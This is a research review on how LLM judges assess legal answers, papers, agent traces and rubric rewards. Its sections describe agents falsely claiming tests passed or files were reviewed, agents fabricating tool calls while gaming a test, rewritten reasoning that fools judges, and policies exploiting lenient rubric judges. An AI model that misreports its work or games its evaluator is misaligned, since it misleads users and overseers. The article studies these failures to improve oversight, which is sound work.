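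The same case also shows how to find a fault in the reasoning without knowing the ruling. In one assessment, GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence strongly supported finding the interference unlawful. An unlawful interference is already a violation, so the analysis should have ended there. Instead, the model went on to the remaining steps and did not predict a violation on that ground, so its conclusion did not depend on the lawfulness step.

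Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for the quality of legal reasoning. But their measure of comprehensiveness also depends on the court, because the students compared each step with the court's assessment. An analysis could cover all the court's points and still weigh them badly. A more direct test would check whether each finding follows from the facts and whether the conclusion follows from the findings.

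The three LLM judges agreed with one another more than the students did. For comprehensiveness, the judges' agreement score was 0.41 and the students' was 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges share a pattern of their own. That may be right, but the students' score is low partly because they gave nearly everything a 4 or 5, and their ratings were within a point of each other 87% of the time. If their ratings were as noisy as 0.09 implies, even a perfect judge would correlate with their average at only about 0.5. The judges were no more generous than the students, and were slightly stricter on comprehensiveness.

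In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 LLMs mark the same 15 Thai bar exam essay answers. Three of the answers reached the right conclusion about a company director's authority but left out the section of the code that decides the question. The official marking rules do not specify how serious this omission is. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The average scores from 22 of the 26 LLMs were in or near the higher range, and no LLM consistently scored as low as the third examiner.

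Both readings of the rules are legitimate, so the lenient scores are not mistakes. The models' agreement could still mislead, because someone who saw only their scores would not know that a qualified examiner would have given the answers almost no credit. Three contested answers to a single question are also a very small sample.

An AI judge given detailed criteria can still mark differently from experts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark model-written judgments for a Polish legal exam. The criteria gave 60 of 100 points to the use of law and the analysis of facts. The official committee failed all the models on this part of the exam, and GPT-4o's marks often differed from the committee's.

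### Integrity concerns alongside high scores

Whole research papers give a judge much more to be impressed by. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote papers reporting experiments that nobody had run, in six variants of the set-up. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed each paper. The researchers had first set two acceptance thresholds by running the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The stricter threshold was the score that gave an acceptance rate closest to the conference's own, about 32%. The looser one was the score at which a real paper had at least an even chance that human reviewers had accepted it.

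The fabricated papers passed the stricter threshold in 32% to 67% of cases, depending on the variant, and the looser one in 49% to 82%. They therefore did at least as well as ordinary submissions, and acceptance by this panel was no evidence that the experiments had taken place.

At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the papers, and nearly all these concerns came from o3. But o3 gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged. The corresponding rates for o4-mini were 50% to 100%, but it flagged so few papers that these figures mean little. Measuring how much a concern lowered o3's scores would also require its acceptance rate for the papers it did not flag.

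Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to check for fabrication as part of their review of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The reviewers raised concerns about more of the papers (86%, up from 57%), but they also accepted more under the stricter threshold (44%, up from 28%). These rates combine real and fabricated papers, so some of the additional papers accepted may have been real ones that deserved acceptance.

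The check was not very informative. With it, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. When detection was its only task, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones, which lowered the ratio to 1.2. GPT-4.1 flagged nothing during reviews. *FLAWS* (2025) cites an earlier study in which models found errors more often when asked to look for them than when asked for a general review. For o3, switching to detection alone increased flags on real papers more than on fabricated ones.

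No human reviewers read the fabricated papers, so it is unclear how well people would have judged them, but people can miss fabrication too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 invented citations in papers that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025, after three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. People and models also seem to be impressed by different things. *LLM-REVal* (2025) paired papers by people with papers by models on the same topics, and selected the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in the scores given by LLM reviewers. The LLM reviewers generally favoured model-written papers, but human readers preferred the human-written paper in 57% of comparisons and the model-written one in 33%.

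### Reputation, tone and rebuttals

A real paper's score can also change while its evidence stays the same. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 100 ICLR submissions, 25 from each of four decision levels ranging from rejection to oral presentation. Two models scored each paper from 0 to 10, first in its original form and again after a single change. The table shows the average shift in score.

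| Change | Gemini 2.5 | GPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says the paper comes from a world-leading lab | +0.21 | +0.29 |
| Prompt says it comes from a lesser-known institution | −0.85 | −0.59 |
| Main claims reworded cautiously | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Main claims reworded boldly | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Confident rebuttal with no new evidence | +0.42 | +0.65 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that AI referees penalise cautious language and that bold language barely changes the score. This describes Gemini fairly well. GPT 5.1 penalised bold wording almost as much as cautious wording, so it may have been reacting to the rewriting rather than to the caution, though neutral rewording made no significant difference to either model.

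Most of the scores rose after the rebuttal, and none fell. The referee had already written its criticisms, and the rebuttal contained only the claim that they were mistaken. Some of the increase could come from asking for a second score, because the comparison was with the referee's first score, not with a second score given without a rebuttal.

### What a noticed flaw should cost

In all three fields, a judge can describe a serious problem and still give a high score. Gemini 3 Pro identified the major error in the trigonometry answer, and o3 raised integrity concerns about papers it scored highly enough to accept. Claude Opus and Sonnet did something similar in the workplace chats, where they doubted a statistic and then relied on its source. Someone who read only the comments would think these judges were stricter than their scores show.

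A judge that objects to a flawed answer may not have found the flaw. In another of their tests, Shah and colleagues asked models to review answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. When any objection counted as a catch, Qwen2.5-14B caught 62% of the errors and Gemma 76%. When the model had to name the clause and say that it was no longer in force, the rates fell to 33% and 24%. These stricter figures are approximate, because the program that applied the rule agreed with a human on only 35 of 50 replies. Jiang and colleagues likewise counted any integrity concern a review raised, even if it didn't identify what was fabricated. Since o3 also flagged nearly half of the real papers, some of its concerns about the fabricated ones were probably general suspicion, which would justify only a small deduction.

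A judge can also be right to keep a score high despite a flaw. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) compared an AI system's scores for manuscripts with the outcomes of peer review. The system underrated some papers that the conference selected for oral presentation. The flaws it found were real, and human reviewers had often raised the same ones, but the reviewers decided that the contribution outweighed the flaw. The system also gave 77 points to a well-written paper that reviewers rejected for its lack of originality. How much a flaw should lower the score depends on whether the conclusion needs the flawed part. A paper can still be sound overall if it overstates a theoretical claim, but an experimental result has no support if nobody ran the experiment.

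Newer judges do better in some settings. On the ten Thai exam answers with clear marking rules, three leading models from 2026 were as consistent with one another as the examiners were. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three LLM reviewers rated accepted papers above rejected ones, but used a narrower range of scores than people did, which limits how far a serious flaw can lower a score. The reviewers in *BadScientist* date from early 2025, and stronger models may catch more fabrications or penalise them more heavily.

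Reference solutions help too. *RefGrader* (2025) reports substantially better proof grading when a judge works through several steps with a set of reference solutions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a reference solution and marking guidelines, was a reasonable proxy for expert graders but not a replacement. Yet Mao and colleagues' judges also had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and even the best misjudged a quarter of the students' answers by two points or more. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend a rule outside the judge's control that blocks acceptance of any paper with an integrity flag unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

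## How judges handle reports that a check was made

An agent that finishes a programming task often ends its message with a line such as "all tests pass". A judge may receive this line alone, a log of the test run, or the result of rerunning the tests. The judge has to take different things on trust in each case.

| What the judge receives | What it can see | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
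| A statement that the tests passed | The agent's sentence | The tests exist, ran on the final code, passed, and cover the task |
| A log of the test run | The commands and their output | The log is genuine and comes from the final code, and the tests cover the task |
| An independent rerun | The result on the delivered code | The tests cover the task |

A judge that only reads text cannot open files, query a database or run code, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out. If the text leaves out the decisive fact, the judge must rely on its general expectations. A statement that the tests passed is weak evidence, as is a model's recheck of its own reasoning, because wrong answers often include them too.

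A log is better evidence of a check than the agent's own report, provided the agent could not have written the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of fake tool calls.

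A genuine log can also come from the wrong run. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numbers from 18 papers that AI research agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the value would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

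Rerunning the tests on the delivered code avoids both problems, and so does using a program that inspects the end result. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such a program matched human judgments on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while an LLM judge that read the trace and screenshots matched them on 95. In some tasks, the evidence, such as a long terminal log, did not all fit on the screen at once. A rerun is only as reliable as its tests, so some newer verifiers, such as *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), run their own checks.

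### False claims of progress

A judge may accept an agent's account even when it also has a record of what the agent did. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this with 800 traces from 659 web tasks, such as shopping and booking travel. The researchers had another model rewrite the reasoning in the traces but left every action and screenshot unchanged, so failed tasks were still failures.

In one task, the agent had to book a stay from March 30 but clicked March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged the wrong date and judged the task a failure. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to include a claim that the website had confirmed the correct date, Gemini judged the same trace a success.

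The researchers compared how often nine judges accepted failed tasks before and after the reasoning was rewritten. Some rewrites changed only the style of the reasoning, while others added false claims about what had happened. False claims of progress raised the false-positive rate of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 percentage points. Changes of style typically raised it by 5 to 10 points, and making the reasoning look slow and methodical had a comparatively small effect.

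The abstract's figure of up to 90% is a relative increase. GPT-4o's rate rose by 27.3 points, from about 29% to 56%, which is a relative increase of 94%. Difficulty interpreting images explains only part of this, because the rate still rose by 17.5 points when GPT-4o was given text descriptions of the screenshots instead.

Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect but did not remove it. The next table shows how much false claims of progress raised each judge's false-positive rate, in percentage points.

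| Judge | Standard instructions | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 36 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |

More computation also helped a little. Taking the majority verdict from 32 GPT-4o attempts instead of four reduced the increase in false positives from about 93% to 84%. These percentages appear to be relative to GPT-4o's original false positive rate. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 8,000 tokens instead of 1,000 reduced the increase in its false positives from about 36% to 22%.

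Removing the agent's reasoning would stop it from misleading the judge, but honest reasoning helps a judge understand what the agent was doing. When the reasoning was removed, the share of real successes that o4-mini recognised fell by about 13 percentage points. Strong warnings caused a similar drop. The researchers conclude that these remedies mostly make judges stricter rather than better at telling real progress from fake. That fits their results, but a judge can miss more real successes and still have become better at telling the two apart overall. A fair test would compare judges at the same level of strictness.

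The experiment measures how judges respond to false claims, not how often agents make them. All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer judges are better at resisting false claims. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) gave judges video clips along with an account from the agent that made them. Three open-weight judges accepted 78% to 90% of the clips in which the required event was visibly missing, while leading closed models largely ignored the agent's account.

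Judges also struggle with agents' false claims when no one has rewritten the text. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In the parts of the test where only the agent could act, it claimed success in 45% to 48% of its failures. In telecom cases, where the customer could act too, the figure was 3%. Advani tried five judges with five kinds of prompt, and no combination scored above 0.65 at separating false claims of success from other runs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple program based on word frequencies scored 0.83. The judges relied on confident closing language, even though the text contained more useful clues.

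### Why assurances escape scrutiny

A report that a check exists can stop a model from looking for it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models look for security flaws in short pieces of code, with notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Some notes contained a false claim that the code had a necessary safety check, such as testing whether a number was negative before using it. Others contained a false claim that a check was missing. The model could refute either kind by reading the code.

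DeepSeek's deepseek-chat caught 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were accurate, but 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had the largest drops of the 11 model configurations, at 19 points each. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they raised the share of repaired functions that deepseek-chat correctly cleared from 67% with accurate notes to 79%.

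The difference seems to come from where the models looked. When a note wrongly said that a check was missing, deepseek-chat usually went to the line in question and found the check. It disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it separately to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Like the models that spotted an impossible correlation only when asked to review it, deepseek-chat could find most of the errors but often did not look for them unless asked.

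Not every model behaved this way. Qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, and Kimi K2.6 flagged so much code as flawed that neither kind of note had much effect. Refuting an assurance may also be somewhat harder than refuting an alarm, because the model has to show that something is missing.

Telling deepseek-chat to treat assurances as unverified claims raised its accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the original code, but only from 38% to 45% on new code, a gain that could be chance. Liu and Gao had picked this instruction because it did best of four on the original code, which probably exaggerated its benefit. Having the model verify the notes in a separate step worked better on new code, with a gain of 12 points for deepseek-chat and a smaller, uncertain one for Qwen-plus.

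### How often agents' reports are wrong

Agents often claim to have read files that they never opened. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five tasks that required reading a set of files, such as auditing a billing service or vetting mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers planted defects in the files and used the tool records to see which files each agent had read. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

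| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Skipped files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Skipped files without saying so | 213 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), and their reports were misleading in 622 of those 774 (80.4%). At most 47% of the claims of a complete review were true (366 of 775), assuming that all 366 agents that had read something from every file made that claim.

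The agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, so admitting a gap was not a sign of better work. This was partly because admissions were more common in the proof task, where the defects were harder to find. A user who reads such an admission at least knows the review is incomplete.

When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the job to other agents, the models covered more files, but half of the incomplete reviews were still presented as complete.

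These rates come from tasks with large, nested collections of files, which the researchers used because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. An LLM judge classified the agents' reports, although it received the list of files each agent had actually read.

Severe cases are much rarer in everyday use. A measurement from August 2026 covered 8,600 real coding sessions, some from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers, and the rest from the researchers' own use of coding agents. Claude Opus 5 judged the transcripts and found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions, meaning the agent made its work sound more complete or better tested than the transcript supported. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such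 as putting untested code into live use.

The two figures are compatible. The 1.8% leaves out milder cases, and in many of the sessions the agent had no long review to cut short. The judge also had trouble spotting omissions and counted a case as severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence, so it probably missed some. Open-source developers and one research group are also not representative of all users. Smyth and colleagues cite another analysis, of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour, not of all sessions.

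Checking a claim afterwards can also be difficult. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) audited ten announcements, posted on a platform for AI agents, that a particular file now contained a fix. Four of the ten (40%) failed the main check, a search for the relevant code in the named file. If the ten were a random sample, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 12% to 74%.

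The 40% is the share of announcements that failed the audit, not the share of fixes that were missing. In two of the four failures, the code was in a different file, and in a third it was in a file with the right name but in a different directory. In the fourth, Lei and Lei later found the code within the area they had searched and could not reproduce their own verdict. The audit therefore shows that the announcements were unreliable about where a fix was, but not that any of the ten fixes was absent.

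Another of their checks required the file to have been last modified at or after the time of the announcement. An agent that made a fix before announcing it would fail this check, even though that is the right order. Lei and Lei also operate the account that made the announcements and carried out the audit themselves. They checked only that the code was present and did not run it, so even the six claims that passed may describe fixes that do not work.

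### When the record has gaps

A record with no entry also acts as a report, because it suggests that someone looked for a problem and found none. In the test of outdated internet standards described earlier, judges accepted many outdated documents because a faulty record omitted their replacements. When Shah and colleagues gave them a complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A program that only looked up each document would have caught all 48, so a test with a complete record does little to measure whether a judge can work out from the documents themselves that one has replaced another.

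Shah and colleagues removed a second random half of the record to see whether the result depended on which entries were missing. All four judges again caught fewer errors than they had from the documents alone. They made no comment on most of the answers they wrongly accepted, so someone reading the verdicts would not have known that the documents and the record disagreed.

The judges had to choose their objections from a fixed list, so they may have detected the conflict but had no way to report it. Shah and colleagues therefore added an option for a record that contradicts the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 outdated documents missing from the record, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude Opus 4.5 for none. The original list therefore explains some of Gemini's failures to report the conflict, but not those of the other judges.

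### Correct flags with wrong reasons

Shah and colleagues found with outdated clauses that a judge can flag a bad answer without having found what is wrong with it. To detect this with internet standards, they also asked about a date before the cited document was replaced, when the same citation was correct. In an early trial, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged the cited document as replaced in 42 of 48 wrong answers, but it also wrongly flagged the document as replaced or not yet published in 43 of 48 correct ones. The likelihood ratio of its flag was about 0.98, so the flag was no evidence of an error. After seeing two worked examples, including one of a correct answer passing, it wrongly flagged only five correct answers.

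The reason a judge gives for objecting matters for other judges as well. In the trial, when Gemini saw only the citation and neither document, it objected to all 24 outdated answers but recognised that the document had been replaced in only 11, so counting every objection as a catch would have overrated it. In the main test, Claude raised some objection to 19 of 48 correct answers that cited the current standard, but never because the document was out of date. It would have been underrated if those objections had been counted as mistakes about dates.

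The same problem affects searches for security flaws. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses memory after releasing it. A model correctly reported this type of flaw but gave the wrong location, because it relied on an outdated comment saying that an earlier function released the memory. An LLM judge also relied on the comment and accepted the explanation. A programmer who followed that explanation could change the wrong line and leave the flaw in place.

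Two security experts reviewed four models' explanations for 64 pairs of flawed and repaired functions. Hu and colleagues report that about 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. This is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, in which 19% to 34% of responses contained unverifiable claims and only Claude Sonnet 5 often cited outside facts. The models also flagged both the flawed and the repaired function in 33% to 58% of pairs, which is better evidence that many correct flags were not based on the flaw.

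## What checklist rewards teach

When a judge's verdicts are the reward, the model being trained learns from every instance in which the judge gives it credit it doesn't deserve. Rubrics now supply the reward for many tasks that no program can check, such as giving medical advice or explaining a field of research.

### From a question to a reward

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, each training question has its own rubric. Physicians or other experts write some of these rubrics, but language models write most of those used for training, often with 20 to 30 criteria per question. The policy writes several answers, typically 8 or 16, and the reward for each is the weighted share of criteria that an LLM judge marks as met:

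$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w is the weight of criterion k, and s is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer earns points for avoiding them.

The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares the answers to the same question by subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

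Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 10 points for the right decision, which is to send the patient to hospital, and 5 points for each of eight reminders, such as drinking enough water. An answer with the right decision and two reminders earns 20 of the 50 points, or 0.4. An answer that misses the decision but gives all eight reminders earns 40 points, or 0.8. If the policy wrote only these two answers, GRPO would score them −1 and +1 and push the policy toward the one that misses the decision, even though the judge applied the rubric correctly.

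Real rubrics contain criteria as easy to satisfy as these reminders. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each. An answer could meet both criteria and still give the wrong ages.

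### Credit for things the answer lacks

A checklist reward can fail because the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric rewards the wrong things even when the judge applies it correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment to separate these failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On medical answers the model gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

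Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous check. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in medicine under GPT-4o-mini, so using a larger policy did not prevent the problem there.

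This rate can rise even if the policy finds no new ways to exploit the judge. As the policy runs out of real improvements to make, it earns fewer new credits that it deserves, so the judge's errors account for a larger share of the new credits. The reward curves are better evidence of harm. Under the weak judge, the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, they ended at 0.316. By these measures, even the policy trained with the weak judge ended better than it started, but later training undid part of the gain.

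Mahmoud and colleagues used two models to sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds.

| What the judge overlooks | Share | Example of what it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Several examples, where the criterion requires at least three with an explanation of each |
| That something is only implied | 34.6% | A recommendation without the required reason for it |
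| The exact claim required | 29.4% | A related concept, or a passage on the right topic |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, in nearly the same proportions.

The panel also made mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, compared with about 80 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 75 for GPT-4o-mini. The panel therefore probably rejected some credits that were deserved.

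*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested more directly whether judges' credit depends on the required content. In one example, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gave credit anyway.

GPT-5.5 then edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training, deleting everything that satisfied a particular criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, they gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Credit was therefore only 1.1 to 1.4 times as likely on these answers when the required content was present, which makes credit very weak evidence that an answer contains that content. The ratio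 could be higher on ordinary answers, because all 1,000 of these had already earned credit once.

### Preferred with the rubric, rejected without it

Using a better judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained under the strong judge with the original model. The panel's models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

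The researchers' explanation is that a rubric can list what an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. The policy supplied 60.4% of safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, but only 33.7% of required factual statements, up from 21.1%. Disclaimers carried 8.4% of the weight but accounted for more than a fifth of the total gain. This evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run.

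The judges without a rubric still had instructions that listed five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions favour the original model's short answers. The reversal was also much milder on HealthBench questions, where these judges preferred the original in about 57% of the cases with a clear winner.

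### What a missed decision costs

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in a newer policy, Qwen3-4B, and attributes it to the weighted sum. The study scores medical answers on *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Ordinary rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

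One test prompt was just "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid an emergency referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

Even before training began, the reward favoured naming relevant items over giving sound advice. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the judge barely detected either serious fault.

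The researchers then tested other explanations for the drop in appropriateness. The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
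| Weighted sum, strong charge for drifting from the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped, but they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may still do harm. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the policies trained with grouped criteria or one overall score wrote much longer answers than the shortened policy and did better.

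Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help either. In the invented example, it would make the decision worth 30 points and leave the two answers tied at 40 out of 70. A strong penalty for drift restored most of the appropriateness, but only by keeping the policy close to where it started.

The size of the loss depended on the judge. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 versus 0.65), though the gap was wider for response complexity (0.45 versus 0.57). A judge from another family, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the policies in almost the same order. With a judge from the training judge's family, there was still a loss, but it was 8.2 points instead of 28.1.

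The training data did not cause the harm. Another version of the policy learned by imitating example answers from the same collection, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its HealthBench coverage was as good as that of the policy trained with the best repaired reward. Choosing the best of six answers optimizes for the rubric score far less strongly than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, which may be why it did less harm. Imitation still lowered scores by 5.7 points on medical exam questions and, in an 8-billion-parameter model, by 12 points on graduate-level science questions.

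### Criteria that stand or fall together

The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

$$s_{\text{group}} = \prod_{i \in \text{group}} s_i \qquad w_{\text{group}} = \sum_{i \in \text{group}} w_i$$

Suppose the invented example groups the decision with the two reminders that the first answer included. That group is worth 20 points, and the other six reminders still count separately. The answer with the right decision still scores 0.4. The answer without it earns nothing for the group but keeps 30 points, so it scores 0.6. The worse answer still scores higher, though the gap has halved.

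Grouping also changes how much each improvement adds to the expected reward. Suppose the policy makes the right decision 20% of the time and includes each of the two grouped reminders 90% of the time, independently. Under the plain sum, raising the chance of the right decision by 10 percentage points adds 0.02 to the expected reward, and the same increase for one reminder adds 0.01. Under grouping, these increases add about 0.032 and 0.007.

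Each ProRubric group also has a *failure clause*, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. One training question comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the question's 32 criteria into four groups, one of which fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. But a failure clause voids only its own group. This group has 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that presents the situation as non-urgent could still earn 0.75.

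Other designs can reduce the whole score to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this if an answer fails any essential criterion, and *CARE* (2026) does it if an answer violates any criterion added to prevent reward hacking. In the invented example, the answer that misses the decision would drop to zero and the other would keep its 0.4, so the better answer would now score higher. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead maps how the criteria depend on one another, so that an answer does not get full credit for a step whose prerequisite is missing.

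Voiding the whole score can leave the policy with little to learn from. If every answer to a question misses the decision, they all score zero, and GRPO has no differences in reward to use. A version of ProRubric with a single all-or-nothing group had a similar problem. In about two thirds of its sets of answers, every answer received the same reward. It ended with slightly lower coverage than the full method (33.5 against 35.0) and the same appropriateness.

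ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in ordinary rubric training, and it also raised coverage. But its appropriateness score of 36.8 was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 45.8, against 62.5 before training. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model's answers leave out more of what the rubrics require. They also note that the groups' scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the total. Judges without a rubric disagreed about which model was better. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model in about two thirds, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 80%.

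### Missing criteria or a bad sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what rubrics leave out, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the criteria are added up. The best evidence for the second explanation is that grouping the criteria, without changing their wording, raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering nearly a third of the loss. Replacing the separate verdicts with one overall score did slightly better, but that is weaker evidence because a judge giving an overall score can also mark an answer down for faults the checklist doesn't mention.

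The same study also supports the other explanation. When the researchers kept the plain sum but added a criterion asking the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose to 34.2, almost as much as grouping achieved. Adding the criterion to ProRubric brought it to 43.1. The new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, so some of the gain comes from training the policy on what the evaluation measures, which is why the researchers leave it out of their method. Still, both the missing criterion and the sum seem to have contributed to the drop, and fixing both left the policy 11 points below the untrained model.

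Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) find in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some aspects of quality get worse as the total score rises, partly because rubrics cover other aspects more heavily and partly because they omit some altogether. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) adds that criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally to the reward even when the judge correctly separates met criteria from unmet ones.

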